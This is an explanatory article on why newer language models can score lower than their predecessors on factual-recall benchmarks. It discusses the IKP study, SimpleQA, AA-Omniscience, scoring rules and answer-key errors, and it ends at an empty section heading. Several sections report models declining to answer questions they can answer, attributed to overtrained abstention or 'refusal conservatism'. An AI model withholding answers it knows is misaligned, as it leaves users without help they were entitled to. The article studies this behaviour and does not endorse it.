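# Why newer language models can score lower than their predecessors on factual recall

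## What factual recall is and why a newer model can score lower

Factual recall is a language model's ability to answer short factual questions from what it learned in training, without a search engine or documents. Researchers measure it by asking a model hundreds or thousands of such questions and counting the correct answers. Newer models often score higher than the ones they replace, but some score lower.

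When asked "What Japanese poet wrote the Hyakunin Isshu anthology?", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 correctly described the anthology as 100 poems by 100 poets but replied that it did not know who compiled it. The answer is Fujiwara no Teika. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports this exchange as one case from a benchmark (IKP) of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Sonnet 4 replaced, declined to answer 15% of the fifth-tier questions, while Sonnet 4 declined 85%. Over the whole benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%.

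When Sonnet 4 wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering (its "thinking" mode), it named Teika and dated the anthology to around 1235, so the model almost certainly had the fact stored. It is much less clear whether the same is true for the rest of the lost points. The newer model may have lost them because it answers "I don't know" more readily, or because it is smaller and holds fewer facts.

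### How a fact gets into a model

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the network makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers to improve its performance. All the numbers that training adjusts are called parameters. Nearly all of them are weights, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. Any facts the model contains about Japanese poetry, for example, are stored in its parameters through training rather than typed in by a person.

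Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, they train the network to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. The resulting base model has what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls "general background knowledge and capabilities", but it does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, which covers all later training, developers use selected examples and feedback to train the model until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. The model learns most facts during pretraining. Post-training mainly shapes how it uses them, including whether it attempts a question when it is unsure.

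According to the 2026 safety report, capability gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from size alone. A model can therefore get much better at mathematics or programming without storing any more facts than its predecessor.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learns individual facts. They resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate states, and added a few passages about invented entities, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. In one set-up, the same passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. At every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to the right words in a test sentence. The probability jumped after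 each appearance of the passage, then fell as training moved on to other text. A model therefore learns a fact gradually over repeated exposures, and forgets some of what it gained after each one.

The version with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than the version with 1 billion, but versions further along in pretraining gained no more per exposure than earlier ones. These models are small by current standards, and the facts were artificial, but the experiment controlled exactly what the models saw and when, which is not possible in studies of finished models.

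### Why rare facts go first

If each appearance of a fact in the training data strengthens the model's recall a little, and forgetting undoes some of that gain, then frequency matters a great deal. Thousands of pages keep reinforcing a common fact, but a fact on only three pages may fade between appearances and never become probable enough for the model to produce it. Chang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for models' poor record on rare facts.

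Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe web text as following a steep power law, in which a small share of knowledge appears constantly and most of it, the "long tail", hardly ever appears. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), counted the pretraining documents that mention both the entities in a question and those in its answer. It found that accuracy depends strongly on that count and that larger models did better on long-tail knowledge.

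Reasoning does little to help a model recover an arbitrary fact it hasn't stored. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling, which follows consistent patterns, with a pet's birthday, which is essentially random. A model can't work out the birthday from patterns, so it has to guess unless it has stored the date.

An entity's fame doesn't reliably show whether a fact about it is rare in this sense. A famous bridge, for example, appears in thousands of texts, but few of them mention the year it opened. Among the most widely documented entities in Li's set, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time.

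A smaller successor should therefore match its predecessor on capital cities and fall behind on obscure researchers. A more cautious successor should show much the same pattern, because models are likely to be least certain about rare facts, so we can't tell from this pattern alone whether smaller size or greater caution caused the drop.

### Correct, wrong or abstained

A response to a factual question can be correct, wrong, or an abstention. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes this usual grading scheme for a benchmark of 4,326 short questions. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A response that names Weghorst but hedges by adding that van Dijk may have scored too is still wrong. Some benchmarks have an additional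 grade. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), for example, marks an answer as partially correct when it is accurate but not detailed enough.

The shares of correct, wrong and abstained responses add up to 100%. If the correct share falls, at least one of the others must rise, but accuracy (correct answers as a share of all questions) does not show which. OpenAI published all three shares on SimpleQA for two of its smaller models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) identifies gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini.

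| Response | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The newer model's accuracy is 2 points lower, but its abstention rate is 51 points higher and its error rate 49 points lower. A few lucky guesses by the older model could explain the 2-point gap. If o4-mini's successor had instead answered 15% of questions correctly and 84% wrongly, and abstained on 1%, it would probably have lost facts or lost access to them, because it would still be attempting nearly every question and getting more of them wrong.

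The hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, brings out the change: about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for its successor. (The system card uses the same term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, so its figures are 75% and 26%.)

A rise in abstentions is harder to interpret than a rise in wrong answers, because a model may abstain whether it has lost a fact or still has it. Models also don't always abstain when they don't know a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, describes asking an open model for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and telling it to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

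Abstaining because of doubt also differs from refusing a harmful request, though the terms overlap. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, and surveys it from the perspectives of the query, the model and human values. The GPT-5 system card tests for disallowed content and factual errors separately. Li calls every "I don't know" a "refusal" and attributes the Sonnet drop to "safety tuning", so a newcomer could easily think the model judged questions about Japanese poetry to be harmful. The questions are harmless, and the issue is how sure a model must be before it answers.

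### Not stored, not retrieved, or withheld

"This model knows less" can describe three situations, all of which an accuracy benchmark scores as zero. The model's parameters may not hold the fact. They may hold it, but the model doesn't recall it when the question is asked that way. Or the model could give the right answer, but its post-training steers it towards "I don't know".

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall, without access to the model's internals. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses were correct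 on either task. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). A model had to pass all four to count as knowing the fact.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both leading models when the study appeared, stored 95–98% of the facts, but when they answered without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Smaller models stored fewer of the facts. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model lacked 85% of them and the 27-billion-parameter model lacked 23%.

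Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. But it could directly recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. A large model is therefore more likely to have stored a rare fact but be unable to recall it directly than to have never stored it. These figures need some caution because the four-question test is strict and developers probably favour Wikipedia in pretraining. Models probably store less than 95% of really obscure material.

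Retrieval can fail even when a model tries many times. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked it above every wrong candidate.

Calderon and colleagues leave unattempted questions out of their grades, so their method largely misses cases where a model knows an answer but declines to give it. Detecting this withholding requires a different test. Models do seem to withhold answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that post-training can overtrain abstention so much that a model declines questions it can answer because the prompt gives it the option.

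Sonnet 4's reply about the Hyakunin Isshu shows how hard it can be to identify why a model failed to answer. The model very likely had stored the answer, since it produced it in thinking mode. Li also placed the question in the third tier, which under the benchmark's rules means that an open model with only 32 billion parameters answered it correctly. Li interprets the case as a retrieval failure that reasoning fixed. But an overcautious model that could retrieve the right name would also write "I'm not certain", and a single exchange isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

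### What a family name guarantees

A model's name reveals very little about how it is related to its predecessor. Sonnet 4 follows 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's catalogue, but the two need not have the same number of parameters, training text or starting weights, and the leading closed labs do not disclose parameter counts. Li compared models' wrong answers for signs that they were related. Models that share weights often give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while independently trained models almost never do. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer on eight of the nine questions that both got wrong. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so on none of fifteen, as unrelated models would. The counts are small, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

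One name can also cover several models. At launch, GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. After a user reached a usage limit, "mini" versions answered instead. Two people who asked "GPT-5" the same question may therefore have tested different models.

### Why recall still matters when models can search

Models often do not search. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 system card that many queries from developers' own software run without browsing. Searching well also takes knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently, and that a model that already has the answer can skip the search, which is slow and costly.

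Search changes how much a lower score matters. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit systems built around search, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can pass the question to a tool. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate. In such a system, a successor that scores lower because it abstains more often may be an improvement, while one that lost facts and kept guessing would be worse.

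### Where to look first

The first thing to check when explaining a particular drop is the scoring, because a different grading rule or question set can lower a score with no change in the model, and this is easy to check. The second is abstention, which means separating the responses that were not correct into wrong answers and abstentions. If abstentions rose, the next step is to test whether the model can still answer when pressed. Any drop that remains after both checks is better evidence of lost knowledge. The main candidates for the cause are then a smaller successor and distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Retraining on different data, reasoning settings and forgetting in later training are best left until last, because outsiders can rarely test them directly and they can be made to fit almost any result.

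## Recorded drops between model generations and the two proposed causes

Most of the drops described here come from the IKP study, in which Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, tried to estimate the undisclosed parameter counts of closed models. Facts take up room in a model's parameters, so a model that can answer enough obscure questions must have at least a certain number of parameters. To calibrate the estimate, Li put the same questions to many old and new models, and some of the newer ones scored below the models they replaced.

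Li published the study in April 2026 and later revised it. The revision covers 201 models from 27 developers and uses a different scoring rule, so its figures differ from those in the first version.

### How the IKP study worked

The 1,400 questions fall into seven difficulty tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them. About 82% of its questions were in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li asked for, because a model can't write questions about facts it can't recall. For the harder tiers, Li took 557 questions from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, and 345 about computer scientists from bibliographic databases. The other 97 were mostly written by hand.

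Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six "landmark" models, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, or into the seventh tier if all six missed it. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, since they were probably ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidates. The capital of Norway is in the first tier, and the founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine, is in the fifth. The tiers reflect what is hard for models, which isn't always hard for people. For example, the year of the Battle of Hastings is in the third tier.

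This method inflates the scores of the landmark models that define the tiers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 defines the fifth tier, so it does well there by construction. Its successor, Kimi K2.6, scored 3 points lower overall, and the method probably accounts for part of that gap.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the responses, and a manual audit put its error rate at 0.1–0.2%. Questions about computer scientists ask for the person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author, and a model that gets only the field right earns half a point. They also tell the model to say so if it doesn't know who the person is. This invitation to abstain appears in 43% of the questions in the three hardest tiers. A successor that abstains more readily than its predecessor will therefore tend to lose points on IKP.

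Overall accuracy is the average of the seven tier scores. Nearly all large models score about 99% on the first two tiers, so a 7-point overall drop means a model lost a combined total of about 50 points across the other five. In the revision, wrong answers and abstentions both score zero. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but Li dropped that rule after an outside audit by Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*. The revision also excludes 89 questions with ambiguous names, leaving 1,311.

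Readers can check a particular drop against the released data. Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), the study's code repository, includes the questions and each model's results, and lists the cost of testing another model as $0.10 to $3. Some of its documentation is out of date, such as a worked example that gives GPT-4.1 an accuracy of 63.9%, where the revised paper has 77.2%. AIMS's *IKP*, a listing from a Stanford lab, has item-level results for 170 models, but it counts abstentions as wrong answers, so readers can't tell whether a newer model abstained or answered incorrectly on a question its predecessor got right.

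### The drops and rises

The table gives overall accuracy for selected pairs of models. The Llama, Gemini and Grok rows come from the full results in the paper's appendix.

| Older model | Newer model | Older score | Newer score | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 73.5% | +22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.5% | 67.6% | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.6% | 61.9% | −5.7 |
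| GLM-4-32B | GLM-5 | 50.6% | 73.7% | +23.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% | 47.1% | −7.2 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 68.6% | 65.4% | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V3.1 | 68.8% | 58.9% | −9.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 57.0% | 52.2% | −4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 39.2% | −4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3% | 62.1% | −4.2 |
| Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | 76.6% | 69.3% | −7.3 |

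Li also reports drops from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini, and among the GPT-5 releases. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models know.

The size of a drop depends on which older model we compare with. GPT-4 Turbo, released between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, scored 72.2%, so GPT-4o lost 6.8 points against its immediate predecessor, about twice the drop from GPT-4. The Opus comparison also skips some releases. Most of the Opus gain came in one step, from 56.1% for Opus 4.1 to 71.1% for Opus 4.5.

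The 3.2-point drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is the least certain. With about 190 questions per tier, the sampling error on a difference between two models is roughly 1 point, so the drop is probably real. But among 201 models, a few differences of that size will occur by chance. Li also ran each question only once per model and didn't measure how much scores vary between runs.

The Haiku drop has a different problem, in that its exact size is uncertain. The appendix also lists the plain share of questions each model got right, without averaging by tier. For Haiku 4.5 this is 48.7%, close to its tier average, but for 3.5 Haiku it is 60.5%, 6 points above its tier average. I can't find anything in the scoring rule that explains the gap. The drop would be 11.8 points using the plain shares, compared with 7.2 using the tier averages. Haiku 4.5 scores lower on both measures.

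### Drops on other tests

*Beyond Questions* (2026) tested how much nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, could state about 200 entities. Its main score, F1, combines precision (how much of what the model stated was right) with recall (how much of the reference information it produced). F1 rose from 0.135 for the oldest model to 0.443 for the newest but dipped at GPT-5 and again at GPT-5.2. Recall fell sharply at both points, while precision stayed between 75% and 88%.

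These two models therefore produced fewer claims, but those claims were about as reliable as before. The models may have stored less knowledge, or their answers may have been more cautious or just briefer. An open-ended task like this has no equivalent of "I don't know", so a short answer scores lower even if the model could have produced more. The two studies also differ on where the GPT-5 line dipped. IKP shows a clear fall at GPT-5.1, while *Beyond Questions* places that model among those with higher recall.

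In OpenAI's own SimpleQA results, accuracy fell 2 points from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, and abstentions replaced most of the wrong answers. Li appears to have tested the same pair on IKP, and found a drop from 65.0% to 56.3%. In IKP's fifth tier, wrong answers fell from 31% to 4%, and abstentions rose from about a quarter of responses to about two-thirds. In both tests, the newer model abstained more and gave fewer wrong answers, but the drop in accuracy was about four times as large on IKP.

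### The two causes, as first stated and as revised

In the first version of the study, Li attributed the drops to two mechanisms. One is refusal conservatism. Li argued that training models on people's ratings of answers after pretraining had made successive models more cautious, so the newer model probably knows the fact but declines to state it. The other is "genuine knowledge transfer loss", which occurs when a smaller student model replaces a larger predecessor under the same family name. Li's example was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

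The revision keeps the first cause but weakens the second, calling the loss "apparent" and saying it cannot be separated from the difference in size.

The word "apparent" is an important qualification. "Transfer loss" means that the teacher had certain facts and that training the student on its outputs failed to pass them on. Testing this would require comparing two small models of the same size, one trained by distillation and one without a teacher. If the distilled model scored lower, distillation would be a plausible cause. Comparing a small student with a large predecessor can't show this, because a small model would be expected to score lower however its developer trained it. "Apparent" also allows that the student may have some of the missing facts but not state them.

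The remaining part of the second cause is the simpler claim that a smaller successor holds fewer facts. This is plausible but hard to check for closed models. Li calculates IKP's size estimates from the same accuracy scores, so using them to explain a drop in accuracy would be circular.

Estimating a model's size from its factual accuracy could be misleading, as DeepSeek V3.1 shows. In Li's calibration, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 points of accuracy, so V3.1's score of 58.9% corresponds to about 150 billion parameters. The real number is almost certainly 671 billion. Li lists no size for V3.1 but gives that figure for V3, V3.2 and another company's modified version of V3.1. The estimated size of Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8, which Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often.

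The revision is less consistent about GPT-4o. In the main text, Li groups it with the later Opus models and Haiku 4.5, and suggests that their drops reflect refusal policy more than lost knowledge. But a chart caption calls GPT-4o a "smaller efficiency-optimized successor". OpenAI has not published either model's size, so "smaller" is a guess.

### What replaced the correct answers

Several of the drops, including DeepSeek V3.1's, happened without any reduction in size. The two Llama 3.1 models have the same number of parameters as the Llama 3 models they replaced but scored almost 5 points lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is larger than V3.2 but scored 60.1% without its thinking mode, against 65.9% for V3.2. A drop of 5 to 10 points is therefore weak evidence that a developer has switched to a smaller model.

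The responses are more informative. The next table breaks them down for the fifth tier, with the older model's figure first. The abstention figures were calculated by subtracting correct and wrong answers from the total, so they may be slightly too high where a model earned half points.

| Models | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 → V3.1 | 64% → 35% | 16% → 4% | 20% → 61% |
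| GPT-4 → GPT-4o | 67% → 56% | 9% → 2% | 24% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 2.5 Flash | 47% → 39% | 44% → 15% | 9% → 46% |
| Llama 3 70B → 3.1 70B | 32% → 22% | 9% → 4% | 59% → 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku → Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 8% | 14% → 11% | 56% → 81% |
| Grok 4 → Grok 4.20 | 88% → 68% | 5% → 32% | 7% → 0% |

If a successor knows exactly what its predecessor knew but needs to be surer before it answers, it will drop its least certain answers first. Those are more likely to be wrong than the answers it keeps, so its wrong answers should fall by a larger proportion than its correct ones. The first four rows fit this pattern. DeepSeek V3.1's correct answers, for instance, fell by just under half and its wrong ones by three-quarters. On the obscure questions that both V3 and V3.1 got wrong, V3.1 gave the same wrong answer as V3 about a quarter of the time, which suggests that DeepSeek built it by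 training V3 further. Because the two models are the same size and their weights are probably related, greater caution is the most likely explanation for most of this drop, although the further training may also have made the model forget some facts.

Haiku 4.5 is a better candidate for lost knowledge than Li's account suggests. In the fifth tier, it lost almost three-quarters of its correct answers but only about a fifth of its wrong ones, and across the five harder tiers its share of wrong answers rose slightly, from about 10% to 11%. This looks more like a model that knows less than its predecessor and is about as cautious. The evidence is indirect, though, and the change in wrong answers in the fifth tier amounts to only a handful of questions.

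Grok 4.20 is the clearest exception. Its abstentions disappeared and its wrong answers rose from 5% to 32%, so greater caution can't explain why it scored lower than Grok 4. Turning on its thinking mode makes it abstain more and doesn't restore the score, which reaches only 66.5% overall. xAI may have made the model smaller or trained a new one on different data. On the 44 obscure questions that both Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 got wrong, they never gave the same wrong answer.

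## Checking whether scoring or the question set produced the drop

The same responses can show a drop under one scoring rule and a gain under another. OpenAI's SimpleQA results for o4-mini (24% correct, 75% wrong) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% correct, 26% wrong) are an example. The table gives both models' scores under the common rules, where C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers and N the number of questions.

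| Scoring rule | Formula | A guess helps if its chance of being right is above | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| F1 | 2C / (N + C + W) | half the model's current F1 | 24 | 30 |
| Wrong-answer penalty of 0.25 | (C − 0.25W) / N | 20% | 5 | 16 |
| Omniscience Index | (C − W) / N | 50% | −51 | −4 |

The newer model scores lower only on accuracy, which gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer.

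F1 is the main score on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions that Google researchers drew from SimpleQA in 2025. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right, C / (C + W). A model that answers only the few questions it is most likely to get right will score poorly because its accuracy will be low. But F1 still rewards some guesses that are probably wrong. o4-mini has an F1 of 24%, so any guess with a better than 12% chance of being right raises its expected F1.

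The Omniscience Index, the main score on AA-Omniscience, subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that under this penalty, a model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they first tested. They suggest that a later version could subtract half a point instead. IKP lets the user choose the penalty, which Li set to 1 in the first version and 0 in the revision.

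When a newer model gives fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones than its predecessor, the two models tie at some penalty per wrong answer. This break-even penalty is the fall in correct answers divided by the fall in wrong answers. For the two OpenAI models it is 2/49, or about 0.04, so deducting even 0.05 points per wrong answer turns the drop into a gain. A break-even penalty well above 1 would mean that the newer model lost several correct answers for each error it avoided, and it would still score lower under any ordinary scoring rule.

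The hallucination rate, W / (N − C), cannot replace any of these scores, because a model that always abstains gets a perfect 0%.

### Two drops on AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. AA-Omniscience originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. The team also tried the questions on models from many labs to make sure they were hard enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, and "25" is partially correct, which the index counts as neither right nor wrong.

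Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026. The table uses results that Jackson and colleagues had published by 4 March 2026, with accuracy and hallucination rates converted into numbers of questions.

| Response | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,354 (55.9%) | 3,315 (55.3%) |
| Wrong | 2,406 (40.1%) | 1,339 (22.3%) |
| Abstained or partially correct | 240 (4.0%) | 1,346 (22.4%) |
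| Omniscience Index | 16 | 33 |

The newer model gave 39 fewer correct answers, which is within sampling error, and 1,067 fewer wrong ones. These changes produce a tiny drop in accuracy but a huge improvement on the index. Neither number shows whether the two models know the same facts. A more cautious model usually loses some correct answers along with the wrong ones, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may be unusually good at spotting its own errors, or it may have gained new correct answers that made up for those it withheld. Determining which explanation is right would require the results for each question.

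Similarly, GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 2.4 points lower than GLM-4.7 on accuracy (both in reasoning mode) but about 37 points higher on the index.

Claude Sonnet 4 also attempted fewer questions than its predecessor, but gained less from doing so. Without thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 1,698 questions correctly and 2,252 wrongly, while Sonnet 4 answered 1,346 correctly and 1,900 wrongly. Both counts fell by 352, so accuracy dropped by 5.9 points while the index stayed at −9.2. Greater caution alone should have raised the share of attempted answers that were right, but that share fell from 43% to 41%. This suggests that Sonnet 4 either judged its own uncertainty poorly or had also lost some facts, so Li's explanation that the Sonnet drop was mostly due to refusal policy may be incomplete.

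Published scores for a single model also change over time. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave the model's index score as 13, but by the following March it was 16. Over roughly the same period, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting both rose from 39% to 41% in accuracy. Several developers probably didn't improve older models by similar amounts, so a change in the questions or the grading seems more likely, though I can't find a published explanation. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 19 February that Gemini 3.1 Pro had cut the hallucination rate by 38 points, whereas the March figures show a cut of 41. Differences of this size don't matter for a 17-point gain in the index, but they could easily create or hide a 2-point drop in accuracy.

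Some published figures are wrong. The March summary gave Claude Opus 4.1 the lowest hallucination rate, 0%, although the underlying data had no entry for it. Its launch results, 36% accuracy and an index of 4.8, imply a rate of about 49%.

### How the penalty reversed the Claude Opus results

The direction of the Claude Opus line differs between the two versions of Li's study. These are the scores Li gives for the models without thinking.

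| IKP version | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, penalty of 1 | 52.4% | 57.9% | 61.1% | 63.1% | 65.7% | not tested |
| Revision, no penalty | 51.1% | 56.1% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 67.6% | 61.9% |

Scores rose at every release through Opus 4.7 when the penalty was applied, and Li took this as a sign that Anthropic was building ever larger models. Without the penalty, scores peaked at Opus 4.6 and then fell twice.

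Wrong answers explain most of the difference. Removing the penalty added about 10 points to the score of Opus 4.6 but only 2 to that of Opus 4.7, so the older model must have given many more wrong answers. These figures are rough estimates, because the versions of the test also differ in their question sets and in how they treat negative scores. The penalty also affects the gain from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, which is 15 points without it but only 3 with it, because Opus 4.5 attempted more questions and got more of them wrong.

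The steady rise in the first version did not hold when Li compared the models in thinking mode, even under that version's own scoring rule. Opus 4.7 scored 66.4%, below the 68.0% of Opus 4.6.

Both sets of scores are valid. Opus 4.7 gives fewer correct answers than Opus 4.6 but also makes fewer mistakes, and the penalty for mistakes determines which change affects the score more. The drop in the revision reflects a fall in correct answers, but it isn't yet evidence of a fall in knowledge.

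### The audit of IKP

The outside audit by Sturb and LawrenceC found a more basic scoring problem in the first version of IKP. According to Li's paper, a tier score could fall below zero if a model gave enough wrong answers, but the code replaced negative tier scores with zero. This helped small models most, because they guess at hard questions and usually miss. Raising their scores made accuracy appear to climb more slowly with size than it did, so the size estimates for the best closed models came out far too high.

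The auditors also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. Most were about computer scientists who share a name with another researcher. After the auditors removed these questions and the floor at zero, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and the estimate for Opus 4.7 fell from 4.0 trillion to 1.1 trillion. The fit also became looser, with a 90% range for GPT-5.5 of about 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. The auditors took the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to small choices, and did not present 1.5 trillion as the true size.

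The auditors found, as the study had, that open models released up to April 2026 recalled no more obscure facts than 2023 models of the same size, whichever controls they added. They also thought the basic idea of estimating a model's size from its stored facts was sound.

Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days, that nobody had reviewed them, and that the paper had been released too early. Li also listed estimates for GPT-5.5 under different combinations of penalties, floors and sets of calibration models, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

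Without a penalty, the floor has no effect, because no score can be negative. The revision removes ambiguous questions and also reports how the estimates vary with the penalty. At a penalty of 0, GPT-4.1 appears to have four times as many parameters as Opus 4.7 (2.2 trillion against 538 billion). At a penalty of 1, both estimates are 1.2 trillion, and at 2 the estimate for Opus 4.7 is slightly higher. The fit to open models is about equally good throughout, so we can't use it to choose the right penalty.

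Li also withdrew the first version's claim that almost every model scores zero on the seventh tier. The best models get 22–28% of those questions right, but their wrong answers had cancelled out the correct ones in the scoring.

Dropping the penalty fixed the inconsistency between the paper and the code, but it also made the benchmark more favorable to models that guess. Li accepts that scores for models that often abstain may now understate what those models know.

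The audit also found a smaller problem in how IKP handles errors. When a request to a model failed, the code passed on an empty answer, which the grader counted as an abstention. One auditor ran out of credit partway through a test, and every GPT-4o mini answer from the fourth tier onwards was recorded as a refusal. A sudden rise in abstentions may therefore come from a billing problem rather than from the model.

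Answers about computer scientists get half marks if they lack a supporting detail. Claude models earned full marks unusually often, perhaps because they tend to volunteer such details. A successor that gives terser answers could lose half points even if it knows just as much.

### Errors in the answer key

If the answer key is outdated, a newer model can score lower than its predecessor because its up-to-date answers are marked wrong. Li found that Wikidata still placed the headquarters of Roku, a streaming company, in Los Gatos, although it moved to San Jose in 2019. Only about a quarter of the headquarters answers that Li checked against the web were right. The auditors found a similar problem with a question about the highest peak in Bangladesh, where newer surveys have changed the answer.

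Li corrected or rewrote many of the questions before releasing the set. Several questions whose answers changed then moved from the seventh tier to the fifth, because models had been giving the right answers and the benchmark had marked them wrong.

Grading instructions can affect scores as much as the answer key. In one example from Jackson and colleagues, a model says it does not know who proposed a thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader is told to count the response as not attempted. Under this rule, a newer model that hedges more will score lower on accuracy even when it names the right person.

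### When a benchmark changes its questions

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version of its benchmark without the questions that most models had come to answer correctly. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it warns that most models score lower because the dataset changed, not because the models regressed. The index is now called the Net Score, but its range and the meaning of zero are the same.

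Suppose a predecessor answers 3,300 of 6,000 questions correctly, or 55%, and its successor answers 3,400, or 57%. The benchmark's developers then remove 1,000 questions that both models get right. The predecessor now has 2,300 out of 5,000, or 46%, and the successor has 2,400, or 48%. Comparing the predecessor's old score with the successor's new one shows a drop of 7 points, even though the successor scores about 2 points higher on either version of the benchmark.

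Composite scores can have the same problem. Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, which averages several tests, included the original AA-Omniscience, while version 5.0.1 uses AA-Omniscience v1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Question selection can also favour one generation of models. When OpenAI collected questions for SimpleQA, it favoured ones that GPT-4 got wrong. This puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage, so a later model could score higher than GPT-4 without knowing more.

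### The same models on different questions

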